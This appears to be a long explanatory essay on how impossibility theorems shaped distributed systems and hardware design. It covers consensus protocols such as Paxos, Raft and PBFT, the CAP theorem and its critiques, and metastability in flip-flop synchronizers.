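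The network also needs to behave well only long enough for the protocol to finish, and Dwork and colleagues calculated limits on how long that takes. Their protocols share a basic method. A process that has found a value acceptable asks the others to switch to it, and decides on it once so many have agreed that no other value can become acceptable later.

### Guessing who has crashed

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), left the network without time limits but gave each process a failure detector, which keeps a list of the processes it suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong, and different processes may have different lists.

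The weakest type of detector in the paper has to meet only two conditions. Each crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one working process, and at least one working process must eventually be free of suspicion from all the other working processes. The detectors may keep making mistakes about the other processes forever, and the processes can still reach agreement if a majority of them keep working.

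A detector of this type usually relies on timeouts. Every process regularly announces that it is alive. If an announcement is late, the detector suspects the sender. If the announcement later arrives, the detector drops the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. On a network with unlimited delays, this scheme can fail, as can any other, because a detector that always met both conditions would make consensus possible and contradict the 1985 theorem. The assumption about timing has moved into the detector. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard course notes, makes the same point when it says that these detectors are an abstraction of time in most systems.

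A designer can then prove a protocol correct from the detector's two conditions without knowing the length of any timeout. A detector that breaks those conditions can stop the protocol from finishing but cannot make it give contradictory answers. Isis, an earlier system, instead forced any falsely suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg later proved in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that a detector supplying less information would not be enough.

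### Paxos and Raft

The best-known practical protocol is Paxos, which Leslie Lamport presented as the rediscovered procedure of a parliament on an ancient Greek island. *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998) first requires that no two legislators' ledgers contradict each other. Blank ledgers would satisfy that requirement, so the parliament also needs a condition under which it eventually passes decrees. Lamport's later paper *Fast Paxos* explains that, because of the 1985 theorem, it isn't enough for this condition to require that enough participants are working, so it must include a further assumption.

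Raft makes the same division and is easier to follow. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which the two designed after struggling with Paxos. They took almost a year to understand Paxos fully, and did so only after reading several simplified explanations and designing their own protocol. In Raft, a group of servers, typically five, keeps copies of a numbered log of commands. One server, the leader, adds each new command to its log and sends it to the others. The command is committed, or final, once a majority has stored it.

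If the other servers receive no messages from the leader for a while, one of them starts a new numbered term and requests votes. A server votes at most once per term, and winning takes a majority, so no term can have two leaders. A server also does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.

Five servers can therefore survive two crashes. The remaining three are a majority, so they can still elect a leader and commit commands. No committed command is lost, because each one was stored on at least three of the five servers, and a new leader needs votes from at least three. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, at least one server that voted for the leader had stored the command, and it would not have voted for a candidate that lacked it. This argument doesn't depend on timing. If a message from an old leader arrives a week late, the servers reject it because its term number is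 out of date.

Four servers could not survive two crashes. If the network split them into two pairs, each pair would have to continue alone in case the other had crashed, and the pairs could then decide differently. In general, surviving *f* crashes takes at least 2*f* + 1 servers. Six servers tolerate no more crashes than five, because a majority of six is four. Under the majority rule, servers cut off from the majority have to stop accepting commands, and the CAP theorem concerns the same kind of sacrifice.

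Raft gives up guaranteed progress. It can keep a leader only if messages take much less time than servers wait before starting an election, and the time between server failures is much longer than that wait. These conditions are easy to meet in a typical data centre, because a round of messages takes 0.5 to 20 milliseconds and a server usually runs for months between failures.

Elections can also stall when several servers time out at the same moment, because each votes for itself and none wins. They may then time out together again, which is a practical version of the endless run in the proof. To prevent this from recurring, each server in Raft picks a random waiting time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so that one usually starts early enough to win.

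Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster, under conditions that encouraged split votes. When every server waited exactly 150 milliseconds, finding a new leader always took more than 10 seconds. Adding a random delay of up to 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With a random delay of up to 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

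Raft's random waits guarantee less than Ben-Or's coins. They make ties unlikely on a network that mostly works, but an adversary who controls the delays could still prevent every election from succeeding. Ongaro and Ousterhout chose random waits because they were easier to understand, not because of the theorem. They had first tried ranking the candidates, but found a new problem after every fix. The theorem explains why a protocol like Raft must be able to stall in some runs, but it provides no method for making those runs rare.

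### Processes that lie

The faults discussed so far are processes that stop. A process that an attacker controls may instead send different false messages to different processes. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine, after a story by Lamport and colleagues about treacherous generals. Without signed messages, a protocol needs at least 3*f* + 1 processes to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, even if network delays have a known limit.

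To see why, take the smallest case and suppose that three processes, A, B and C, could reach agreement even though one of them may lie. The two honest ones must make the same decision, and if they start with the same value, they must choose it. Take two copies of each process's program and connect them in a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, with C′ next to A. Start A, B and C with 0 and A′, B′ and C′ with 1. Each copy is connected to one copy of each of the other two programs, just as in the original three-process system, so it runs as usual.

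B and C both start with 0. They receive the same messages as they would in an ordinary trio in which A was the liar, sending B the messages A sends in the ring and C the messages A′ sends. So they must both decide 0. Similarly, A′ and B′ must both decide 1, because they receive the same messages as in a trio in which C is lying. But C and A′ are also neighbours, and they receive the same messages as in a trio in which B is lying. They must therefore agree, yet C has decided 0 and A′ has decided 1.

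The proof that three computers can't reach agreement when one is faulty and may send false messages also rules out agreement in larger groups with too many faulty members. If six processes could agree despite two faulty ones, three computers could run two processes each and agree despite one faulty computer.

Signatures weaken the argument, because a liar can no longer invent messages from other processes. Dwork and colleagues give the following minimum numbers of processes for surviving *f* faults with a deterministic protocol:

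| Fault | Delays have a known limit | Limit holds only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number may fail | 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Lying, with signatures | any number may fail | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Lying, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |

The middle column is the one that matters for most networks, and signatures do not reduce the number of processes needed there. With four processes and one possible liar, a process cannot wait for more than three replies, because the liar may stay silent. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest and won't support two conflicting decisions. With only three processes, the groups would have two members each, and the only member they share might be the liar.

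Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov built their 1999 protocol PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance) on this arithmetic. It uses 3*f* + 1 servers and proceeds when 2*f* + 1 of them agree, so it needs four servers to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. Later blockchain protocols such as Tendermint adapt the rule by giving each participant votes in proportion to the funds it has staked and requiring more than two thirds of the votes. Bitcoin lets anyone join and relies on computing work instead of counting votes, so the rule does not apply to it in this form.

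The formula requires an assumption about how many servers will be faulty. If all four servers run the same program, one bug may make them all send false messages at once, so the extra servers help most when their faults are independent.

### Did the theorem produce the protocols?

The impossibility proof clearly led to some of this work. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published the theorem in September 1982 as an MIT report, *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. Ben-Or cited the report in a conference paper in August 1983. Dwork and colleagues presented the first version of their work a year later, and both they and Chandra and Toueg explained their models as ways to escape the theorem.

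The case of Paxos is less clear. In *My Writings*, Lamport (2024) recalls that colleagues at a research laboratory run by the computer maker DEC built a file system called Echo in the late 1980s. They said it would keep its data consistent through any number of crashes and make progress whenever a majority of its machines were working. Lamport decided this was impossible, tried to prove it, and discovered Paxos instead.

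Lamport's account of Paxos in *My Writings* credits Dale Skeen with seeing that such a protocol needs three phases, and does not mention the 1985 theorem or the work on partial synchrony. But *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (DISC, 2007), which honored the partial synchrony paper by Dwork and colleagues, lists Paxos among the solutions that followed from it. This is possible, since their work first appeared in 1984 and *The Part-Time Parliament* (Lamport, 1989), the first Paxos report, came out five years later. The dates can't show that one led to the other, though, and a prize committee has reason to be generous. Lamport's memory isn't decisive either, since he warns in *My Writings* that he has most often forgotten the influence of other people's work.

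Lamport's suspicion about Echo was also partly right. The 1985 theorem had already shown that what the builders promised was impossible on a network with no limit on delays. Paxos always guarantees the consistency they promised, but it guarantees progress only under an extra condition. An attempt to prove a limit, rather than the 1985 theorem, led to the protocol.

Theorists did not immediately recognise what Lamport had found. Lamport sent the Paxos paper to several of them, including Lynch, who had co-written both the impossibility theorem and the paper on partial synchrony. Lamport later asked them by email whether a database could survive the failure of all its processes without losing consistency, and resume once more than half were working again. None of them connected the question with Paxos.

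Engineers building a storage system called Petal at Lamport's laboratory were the first to use Paxos. They had tried to follow a textbook description of an older protocol and given up. Paxos had the properties they needed, and Lamport was there to help. Butler Lampson, another early supporter, called Paxos the most fault-tolerant way to reach consensus without real-time guarantees in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* (1996). Viewstamped Replication, a similar protocol by Brian Oki and Barbara Liskov, came out of work on distributed transactions at about the same time as Paxos. Raft grew out of frustration with Paxos.

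The theorem therefore led directly to randomised consensus, partial synchrony and failure detectors, but the protocols that engineers adopted owe at least as much to the needs of particular systems. The theorem's clearest practical use is to check what a protocol's designers promise. If they claim that a deterministic protocol will always finish despite a crash, they must be assuming something about timing or failure detection, and an engineer should find out what before using the protocol.

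## Did the CAP theorem guide database designers or mislead them?

Under the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, a database whose network can split must give up either consistency or availability during a split. A bank may accept Raft's approach, in which the smaller side stops work, but an online shop may prefer to keep taking orders everywhere and resolve contradictions later. Engineers usually quote the theorem as "pick two of three", a slogan that is older than the proof and much less precise.

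### The systems came before the slogan

In the mid-1990s Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, built a search engine on clusters of ordinary machines and co-founded Inktomi. Brewer (2012) recalled in his conference slides, *QConSF 2012*, that the engine did not use a standard database because Informix, a commercial one, was ten times slower. A search engine can also tolerate missing data, so if one machine in a hundred fails, it can leave out about 1% of its data and still answer every query.

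In 1997 Brewer and colleagues named this style BASE, for "basically available, soft state, eventual consistency". Eventual consistency means that copies of data may differ for a while but become the same once updates stop and messages get through. The name was a play on ACID (atomicity, consistency, isolation, durability), the traditional guarantees for database transactions. BASE got a poor reception because, in Brewer's word, ACID was "sacred".

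Brewer then noticed that other systems had made similar choices, and worked out CAP while teaching in 1998. It appeared in print in 1999 and reached a wider audience through Brewer's keynote talk in July 2000. The slides, *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (2000), call CAP a theorem, although nobody had yet proved it. They state that a system that shares data can have at most two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. In their examples, single-site databases give up partition tolerance, majority protocols give up availability, and web caches give up consistency. The slides also recommend mixing these approaches. Inktomi itself used ACID for user profiles and for the logs its revenue depended on.

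By Brewer's account, nothing changed for a while. His 2001 article about running giant internet services does not mention CAP, as the blog post *Lessons from giant-scale services* (2011) points out. The conflict between consistency and availability is also older than CAP, and *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) traces it back to 1975.

### What Gilbert and Lynch proved

Two years after Brewer's keynote, Gilbert and Lynch proved his conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). They first defined each of his terms precisely.

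In the CAP theorem, consistency means that the system behaves like a single up-to-date copy of the data. Each operation appears to happen at one instant, so a read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value or a later one. (The C in ACID instead means that transactions preserve the database's rules, such as that no two customers share an account number.) Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a reply, however late. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

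Suppose two servers, East and West, each record whether the last seat on a flight is free. Suppose also that some algorithm meets all the requirements, and that the network loses every message between the servers.

1. A customer books the seat through East. East has to reply eventually, and no message from West will ever come, so at some point it confirms the booking on its own.
2. Another customer then asks West whether the seat is free. West also has to reply eventually. It has received the same messages from East as it would have if nobody had booked, namely none, so it gives the same answer: the seat is free.
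3. A single up-to-date copy would have answered that the seat was taken. The algorithm has therefore broken the consistency requirement.

With more servers, the same argument works for any split into two groups. The wrong answer can occur even if the network recovers as soon as West has replied.

Servers without clocks face this problem even when no messages are lost, because West cannot tell a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch showed that such servers cannot guarantee both replies and consistency, even if consistency is required only when every message arrives. Clocks make this weaker goal possible if each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. West can then ask a central server for the latest value, wait long enough for an answer, and use its own copy only if none comes. It gives stale answers only when the network has lost a message. Gilbert and Lynch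 also described a version of this protocol that limits how long answers can stay stale after the network recovers.

### What "pick two" left out

The slogan presents consistency, availability and partition tolerance as properties a designer can choose among freely. Consistency and availability are design goals, but partitions happen when cables break or switches fail, whatever the designer chose. During a partition, even a database that has "given up" partition tolerance must refuse some requests or risk answering them wrongly. *The CAP theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, questions how a "consistent and available" system differs from a "consistent and partition-tolerant" one, since both lose availability in a partition.

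A database can also be both consistent and available while its network works properly, although the slogan makes the choice sound permanent. The proof relies on messages being lost or delayed. According to Papers I Read's *Harvest, Yield, and Scalable Tolerant Systems*, the 1999 paper by Armando Fox and Brewer already included a more gradual version, in which stronger guarantees about any two of the properties mean weaker guarantees about the third.

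The word "available" probably caused the most trouble. If a partition cuts off two servers of a five-server Raft cluster, the cluster is unavailable in the theorem's sense, because two working servers can't process requests. But customers who can reach the other three may notice nothing. Fox and Brewer had asked only that a customer could always reach some copy of the data, while Gilbert and Lynch required every working server to respond. As Kleppmann points out, many systems with excellent uptime fail this stricter test, and a system that passes it can still be down for a customer who can't reach any server. An engineer who takes "available" to mean "rarely down" may give up consistency to get uptime that a consistent database already provides.

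### What Dynamo's designers cited

*Brewer's CAP Theorem*, a popular account, compares the effect of Brewer's keynote on internet business to that of an early Sex Pistols concert on music. Dynamo, the storage system behind Amazon's shopping cart, is a good test of this claim. It inspired Cassandra, Riak and Voldemort, as *Dynamo* (2026) recounts. These were among the NoSQL databases, which dropped the standard query language SQL and usually also transactions that span several machines.

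*Amazon's Dynamo* (2007), the paper in which Amazon's engineers published their design, describes the conflict between strong consistency and availability as well known from "very early replicated database works", citing an IBM report from 1979 and an article by Philip Bernstein and Nathan Goodman from 1984. Its 24 references include neither Brewer's keynote nor the 2002 proof. They do include a 1997 paper on cluster services that Brewer co-wrote, cited for the claim that databases with ACID guarantees tend to have poor availability. The engineers may well have known the theorem, but they based their case on older database research and on practical experience, including Brewer's.

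Amazon's business needs determined what Dynamo would give up. Amazon wanted customers to be able to add items to their carts even if disks were failing or tornadoes were destroying data centres. Refusing an update would annoy a customer, but a mistake in a cart could be corrected before payment. Dynamo is therefore designed never to reject a write, and any contradictions are resolved when the data is next read.

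To find conflicting versions of a cart, Dynamo attaches counters to each version showing how many updates each server has handled. Suppose server A stores a cart containing a book, with the counter A:1. Server A then adds a lamp, which gives A:2. Meanwhile server B, which has seen only the first version, removes the book, which gives A:1, B:1. One version replaces another only if none of its counters is lower. Because A's counter is higher in one version and B's is higher in the other, Dynamo keeps both and passes them to the shopping cart program, which merges them by keeping every item in either version. The merged cart contains the lamp and the book, even though the customer had removed the book.

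Amazon's Dynamo database rarely returned conflicting versions of a shopping cart. Over 24 hours, 99.94% of requests to the cart service found exactly one version. The engineers reported that increases in conflicting versions came from many programs, usually automated ones, writing at the same time, and not from failures. Most of the inconsistency that Dynamo's users had to handle therefore arose while the network was working, when the CAP theorem does not require inconsistency.

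### Which failures matter?

Other builders of NoSQL databases did use CAP as their reason for giving up consistency. In April 2010 Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT, attacked this argument in *Errors in Database Systems, Eventual Consistency, and the CAP Theorem*, published on the website of Communications of the ACM. He argued that designers also need to consider other kinds of error. If a faulty program deletes the wrong records, the deletion will spread to every copy, and eventual consistency won't bring the records back. The Amazon engineer James Hamilton wrote in *Stonebraker on CAP Theorem and Databases* that such data is gone unless somebody kept an offline copy.

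VoltDB (now Volt Active Data), a database company Stonebraker co-founded, went further in a follow-up, *Clarifications On The CAP Theorem And Data-Related Errors* (2010). It argued that giving up ACID transactions is a poor tradeoff because partitions are less frequent than other errors. The company was selling a database with ACID transactions, so it had a stake in this conclusion.

The Paper Trail's *CAP confusion* (2010) agreed with Stonebraker that people overused the theorem. Companies mostly spread a system over several machines to make it faster and to avoid depending on any one of them, and CAP does not directly address either aim. But the post objected to how Stonebraker described partition tolerance. The University of Washington notes add that a single server that cannot reach the others counts as a partition, and that this happens more often than a split between two large groups.

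Stonebraker's argument shows that CAP alone is a bad reason to abandon transactions. Whether designers can safely neglect partitions is a separate question that depends on how often partitions happen and how much damage they do.

### How often networks split

Some of the earliest figures come from Chubby, a Google service that other programs use to coordinate their work. The 2006 paper *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* lists 61 outages over a few weeks in a sample of Chubby's clusters, or "cells". The data covered 700 cell-days, which later accounts often misreport as 700 days. Most applications could tolerate an outage of less than 30 seconds, and only nine outages lasted longer. Network maintenance caused four of these, suspected connectivity problems two, software errors two, and overload one.

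So six of the nine serious outages involved the network, although nine is a small number and maintenance does not always cause a partition. Chubby also lost data six times in a few dozen cell-years of operation, four times because of software errors and twice because of operator mistakes. Its record therefore supports Stonebraker on lost data but not on outages.

Google later published quite different figures for Spanner, a database that spreads its data around the world and keeps it consistent, using Paxos within each group of copies. In a breakdown of Spanner's internal incidents published in 2017, users caused 52.5%, for example through overload or misconfiguration, and the network caused 7.6%. Most user errors affected only the user who made them. Excluding user errors, the network caused about 16% of incidents. The breakdown counts incidents regardless of how much harm they did, and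 many never became outages. The network had not caused any large outage, and the two biggest outages came from software bugs that hit every copy of a database at once.

Spanner owes much of its reliability to Google's spending on its network. Google runs it on a private network and typically connects each data centre to that network by at least three independent fibres. If a partition happens anyway, Spanner gives up availability where it has to. But it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the teams that use it can mostly ignore the possibility of failure.

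Few companies have such a network. Peter Bailis and Kyle Kingsbury collected public reports of network trouble up to 2013. In several Microsoft data centres, an average of about 41 links failed each day, and the median repair took about five minutes. Over five years, a network connecting sites across California had 508 partitions that isolated some of its machines, or about two a week.

Some of their cases show that a short partition can do lasting harm. In December 2012 a fault blocked traffic between parts of GitHub's network for 90 seconds. File servers ran in pairs, and each server in a pair classed the other as dead and sent it an order to shut down. The orders arrived when the network recovered, and in some pairs both servers went down. Repairing the damage took five hours. In another case, a VoltDB user lost a lot of data because both servers kept running independently after a network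 failure. The feature that would have detected this was switched off.

We cannot tell from the collection how common such damage is, because it consists largely of reported failures and leaves out the networks that ran without trouble. Bailis and Kingsbury concede that some networks are reliable. Engineers at large financial firms told them that they rarely, if ever, saw a partition. But the GitHub case suggests that how often partitions happen is a poor guide to how much harm they do, since the outage lasted 200 times as long as the partition. A designer can decide in advance what each server should do when it loses contact, which takes much less work than repairing the data afterwards.

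### Delay without a partition

Daniel Abadi, a database researcher then at Yale, raised a different objection, that NoSQL databases typically give up consistency all the time, even though the theorem requires a sacrifice only during a partition. His paper *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* (2012) concludes that CAP influenced design less than people thought, and that speed mattered more. Keeping distant copies consistent means waiting for messages between them. *Trade-offs in Replicated Systems* (Guerraoui, Pavlovic and Seredinschi, 2016) puts the delay at more than 100 milliseconds per request for copies spread around the globe.

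Amazon's paper fits this explanation. One page of Amazon's shop could need replies from more than 150 services, so each service had to be fast almost every time. A typical agreement between two services required a reply within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests.

Abadi proposed replacing CAP with PACELC. If there is a partition (P), a designer chooses between availability (A) and consistency (C). Else (E), the choice is between low latency (L), meaning short delays, and consistency (C). PACELC is a classification of designs, but theorems support the tradeoff between latency and consistency. Richard Lipton and Jonathan Sandberg proved one for sequential consistency, which requires only that all operations fit into a single order that preserves the order of each user's own steps. If a message takes time *d* to arrive, the times for a write and a read must add up to at least *d*.

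To see why, suppose two clerks in different cities want the same seat. Each records a claim on the local server and then checks for a claim by the other. If both steps take less than *d* in total, both clerks can finish before either server receives a message from the other, and neither finds a rival claim. This could not happen if the four steps took place in a single order, because the clerk who claimed second would check after both claims were recorded and find the first.

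Kleppmann collected the known limits of this kind:

| Guarantee | Fastest possible write | Fastest possible read |
|---|---|---|
| A single up-to-date copy | grows with network delay | grows with network delay |
| Sequential consistency | grows with network delay | need not wait for the network |
| Causal consistency (nobody sees an effect before its cause) | need not wait for the network | need not wait for the network |

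Under sequential consistency, a designer can also choose fast writes and slow reads. Causal consistency, with a guarantee that copies eventually match, is the strongest level at which no operation has to wait for the network. Such limits are often more useful to a designer than CAP because they apply during normal operation and involve a quantity the designer can measure.

### Is the theorem itself sound?

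Kleppmann also found gaps in the 2002 proof. Only working servers have to reply, so an algorithm could meet the availability requirement by deliberately crashing every server that loses contact with the majority. A more serious gap concerns how long partitions last. The theorem sets no deadline for replies, so if every partition eventually ends, a consistent database can wait until then to reply and still count as available. The proof therefore works only if a partition might last forever. But in a partition that lasts forever, the two sides never learn of each other's updates, so eventual consistency is impossible too. Read strictly, the theorem does not support the conclusion many engineers drew from it, that eventually consistent databases can stay available when strongly consistent ones cannot.

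Kleppmann then repaired the argument by considering runs in which every message eventually arrives, although the servers cannot count on it. Servers that must always reply can still achieve eventual consistency in all these runs, but they cannot always behave like a single up-to-date copy. This restores the distinction, but Kleppmann calls the result "arguably not very interesting" and would rather measure how much longer requests take as the network slows down.

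The gaps matter because the proof defines availability without a deadline, while a customer will wait only so long for a web page. If a server has to answer within half a second and a message from the other side takes longer, the server must answer without it or report a failure, whether the network is broken or merely slow. The gaps do not make it possible to build a database that the theorem forbids.

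### Brewer's revision

Brewer came to a similar view in 2012. On the slides for the *QConSF 2012* talk, Brewer called "pick two" the right phrasing for 2000, but probably not for 2010. A server that waits too long for a reply is effectively partitioned, and its program must either cancel the operation or proceed and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the decision. In a diagram of possible designs, CAP rules out just one small corner, where availability and consistency are both perfect during a partition. Brewer also listed things that CAP does not require, such as giving up consistency, transactions or SQL, and thought that many projects had given up more than they needed to.

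The new advice was to plan for partitions in three steps: detect them, decide which operations may continue, and repair the data afterwards. Cash machines already work this way. A machine that loses contact with the bank can keep paying out up to a limit, say $200. This gives up some consistency to keep small withdrawals available, and some availability because larger withdrawals are refused. If an account holds $300, its owner could take $200 from each of two disconnected machines and overdraw the account by $100. Deposits and withdrawals give the same total in any order, so the balance is correct once the machines reconnect, and the bank can charge an overdraft fee.

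The right limit depends on how much the bank is willing to risk and whether it can recover the money. The plan also suits operations that can be reversed, such as a mistaken charge, better than those that can't, such as a missile launch, which Brewer's slides mention in passing.

On his blog, DBMS Musings, Abadi strongly supported the revision but still preferred PACELC because it treats delay as an equal concern. Gilbert and Lynch also looked back at the theorem in 2012. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* describes systems whose parts make different choices, much as Brewer had recommended in the keynote.

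The theorem's influence on designers was therefore mixed. Brewer wanted to persuade them that a database without full ACID guarantees could be a respectable design, and the slogan helped him do so. But it was a poor guide to what they should build, because it led them to treat a limit on behaviour during partitions as a reason for weaker guarantees at all times.

### What became of availability-first databases

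Many of these databases have since added stronger guarantees. An article on eventual consistency in ACM Queue describes research showing that a system can remain highly available and still offer causal consistency and several of the ACID properties. Cassandra, which began as an imitation of Dynamo, in 2013 added an optional operation that uses Paxos to get agreement among the copies before it changes a record.

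Amazon also moved away from Dynamo's method of handling writes when it launched DynamoDB, a cloud database, in 2012. Within a region, each group of copies uses Paxos to choose a leader, and customers can request reads guaranteed to be up to date. For tables copied across several regions, Amazon at first offered only eventual consistency.

Since 2025 customers have also been able to choose strong consistency across regions. A table that uses it must span exactly three regions, and a write succeeds only after at least one other region has stored it. A region that loses contact with the other two therefore cannot accept writes, as the theorem requires. Every write also has to wait for a message to travel between regions, which is the delay Abadi described. Eventual consistency remains the default, so a shop can still choose, as Dynamo's designers did, to risk a deleted book reappearing rather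 than a slow or refused order.

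## Can a theorem tell designers exactly what a system needs?

The CAP theorem shows that a database must give up either consistency or availability during a network partition. It doesn't specify how long a server should wait, what hardware it needs, or which parts of a program could run without waiting. Work on three other limits has given more specific answers. It produced a formula for how long a circuit should wait, a ranking of processor instructions, and a test of whether a distributed program needs coordination, meaning that a computer waits for messages from others before it answers.

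### A problem that experts refused to believe in

The parts of a chip work in step with a clock, but a signal from a keyboard, a network cable or a part with a different clock can change at any moment. At each tick, a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, records whether the incoming signal is 0 or 1. In effect, this determines whether the change came before or after the tick. If the two almost coincide, the flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1, a state engineers call metastability. Until it settles, one part of the chip may read the bit as 0 while another reads it as 1.

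Charles Molnar recalled in *Metastability Lecture* that the designers of the LINC, a laboratory computer, ran into the problem in 1963. An outside signal could make the LINC skip an instruction, but if the signal changed just at a clock tick, only some bits of the instruction's address changed and the computer jumped to an unintended place. The designers applied the textbook remedy, a flip-flop that made a single decision for all the bits, but the computer still occasionally lost control.

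*Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), a report by Molnar's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, recounts that from 1966 to 1971 most engineers either doubted that the problem existed or thought it had no noticeable effect. Journals rejected at least two papers on it, and an editor who printed a third as a short note was sure that its author was mistaken. Molnar remembered a reviewer who argued that every expert would know about such an important problem, that the reviewer was an expert and did not know about it, and that "therefore it must not exist".

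Photographs of malfunctioning flip-flops began to change minds in late 1971. At a workshop the following April, engineers heard evidence of failures in the machines that relayed messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and in computers made by Honeywell and DEC. Chaney and Molnar (1973) published such photographs in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* and warned that no fixed wait is long enough to guarantee that a flip-flop has settled. They knew of no flip-flop on the market whose specification let a designer predict how often it would fail. Their laboratory also examined a chip sold specifically for synchronizing signals. With a 1 MHz clock and 100 incoming signals a second, it would produce a malformed pulse about every 17 minutes, although most of these would probably do no harm.

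Even so, Marino (1981), in *General theory of metastable operation*, still described the phenomenon as neither well understood nor widely appreciated.

### Why no deadline is safe

The proof relies on continuity, the assumption that a tiny change in a device's input makes only a tiny change in what the device does over any fixed period. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017, written by 1976), Lamport and Palais consider a device that receives one pulse on wire A and one on wire B. It must answer with a positive pulse if A's came first and a negative pulse if B's did. If the pulses arrive at nearly the same time, either answer is acceptable.

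The device cannot always answer before a fixed deadline. It gives a positive pulse when A is well ahead and a negative pulse when B is well ahead. If B's pulse is shifted earlier by tiny amounts to get from the first case to the second, then by continuity the device's output up to the deadline changes gradually from a positive pulse to a negative one. It must pass through outputs that are neither, so for some timing of the pulses the device has not answered by the deadline. A later deadline only narrows the range of timings for which this happens.

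Continuity applies to a flip-flop even though, as engineers objected, it has only two stable states. Its final state jumps from one to the other as the input timing varies, but its state at any given moment changes continuously. Close to the balance point, the flip-flop takes longer to settle. Noise doesn't solve the problem, because it can push a flip-flop into balance as well as out of it, and it makes the bad timings impossible to predict.

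A third proposal was to decide close cases arbitrarily. A 1966 memo from the Washington University laboratory describes a woman with two doorbells who always answers the one that rang first. She resolves to toss a coin when she can't tell which rang first. But then she has to decide whether she can tell, and that question has borderline cases too.

*IEEE Transactions on Computers* rejected the paper by Lamport and Palais because, according to Lamport, the engineers who reviewed it could not follow the mathematics. Lamport then tried to reach other scientists with an essay about everyday cases, such as a driver who hesitates too long at a yellow light. In 1984 one reviewer for *Science* thought the essay had major philosophical importance, and another suspected it was an elaborate joke. *Science* rejected it, and Lamport gave up on *Nature* after two successive editors raised much the same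 objections. A physics journal published the essay in 2012.

Lamport and Palais cautioned that their equations describe a real circuit only approximately, so the proof supports the conclusion that the circuit must sometimes take far longer than usual, but not that it could hang forever. Even the weaker conclusion is a serious problem when a circuit must respond by a deadline. *On the unavoidability of metastable behavior in digital systems* later extended the result to a wide range of inputs that occur in practical circuits. Friedrichs, Lenzen and Függer (2016) explain in *Metastability-Containing Circuits* that, by Marino's result, no digital circuit can reliably detect metastability, so adding a detector would only create the same problem in the detector.

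### How long to wait

The theorem rules out certainty but contains no numbers. The numbers come from a model of how a flip-flop settles, which Ginosar (2011) derives in *Metastability and Synchronizers*.

When a flip-flop is caught between 0 and 1, any small imbalance between its two sides grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in every interval of length τ, a constant of the circuit. To take an extra τ to settle, the flip-flop must start 2.7 times closer to perfect balance, which is 2.7 times less likely. The probability that it still hasn't settled after a time *t* is therefore exp(−*t*/τ).

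It starts to hover only if the data changes within a short window around the tick. Call the length of this window *T*. If the clock ticks *f* times a second and the data changes *g* times a second at random moments, this happens *T* · *f* · *g* times a second. Multiplying by the probability that the flip-flop is still undecided gives the rate of failures, and the mean time between failures is the inverse:

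MTBF = exp(*t*/τ) / (*T* · *f* · *g*)

Suppose τ and *T* are both 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock runs at 1 GHz and the data changes 100 million times a second. The flip-flop then starts to hover 5 million times a second. If the circuit allows 1 nanosecond for settling, *t*/τ is 20, and exp(20) is about 485 million. Dividing that by 5 million gives one failure about every 97 seconds. With 2 nanoseconds, *t*/τ is 40 and failures are about 1,500 years apart. Kinniment (2009) gives a rule of thumb that a settling time of about 35τ leads to one failure a century, which is close to the 37τ this example would need.

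Designers usually give the first flip-flop time to settle by placing a second one after it, which reads the first one's output a tick later. This circuit, called a synchroniser, adds a delay of one or two ticks. Designers add more flip-flops when conditions are harsh. In one of Ginosar's examples, with low voltage and high temperature, a synchroniser with two flip-flops fails every minute or two, one with three fails about once a month, and one with four lasts more than 1,000 years.

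Even 1,500 years between failures may not be enough, because a chip with 1,000 such synchronisers would fail about every 18 months. Ginosar therefore advises making each one at least 1,000 times more reliable than the whole system needs to be. The time between failures is also extremely sensitive to τ, which rises when the supply voltage is low or the temperature is extreme. If τ doubled to 100 picoseconds in the example above, the time between failures would fall from 1,500 years back to 97 seconds.

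*Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs (2025)* still gives the formula as the basic measure of reliability. The formula also assumes that the data changes at random moments relative to the clock. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits (2026)* explains that engineers who provoke metastability on purpose cannot use the formula. Circuits that synchronize several clocks break the assumption in normal use, because their signals are meant to arrive close to the clock tick.

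The formula does not cover every mistake. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up during ground tests. Its designers had passed one signal through two separate synchronisers. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and the contradiction switched on too many units at once. Designers now use software to check that every signal between clocks passes through a proper synchroniser. The compiler for *Arch (2026)*, a hardware description language, rejects direct connections between parts with different clocks.

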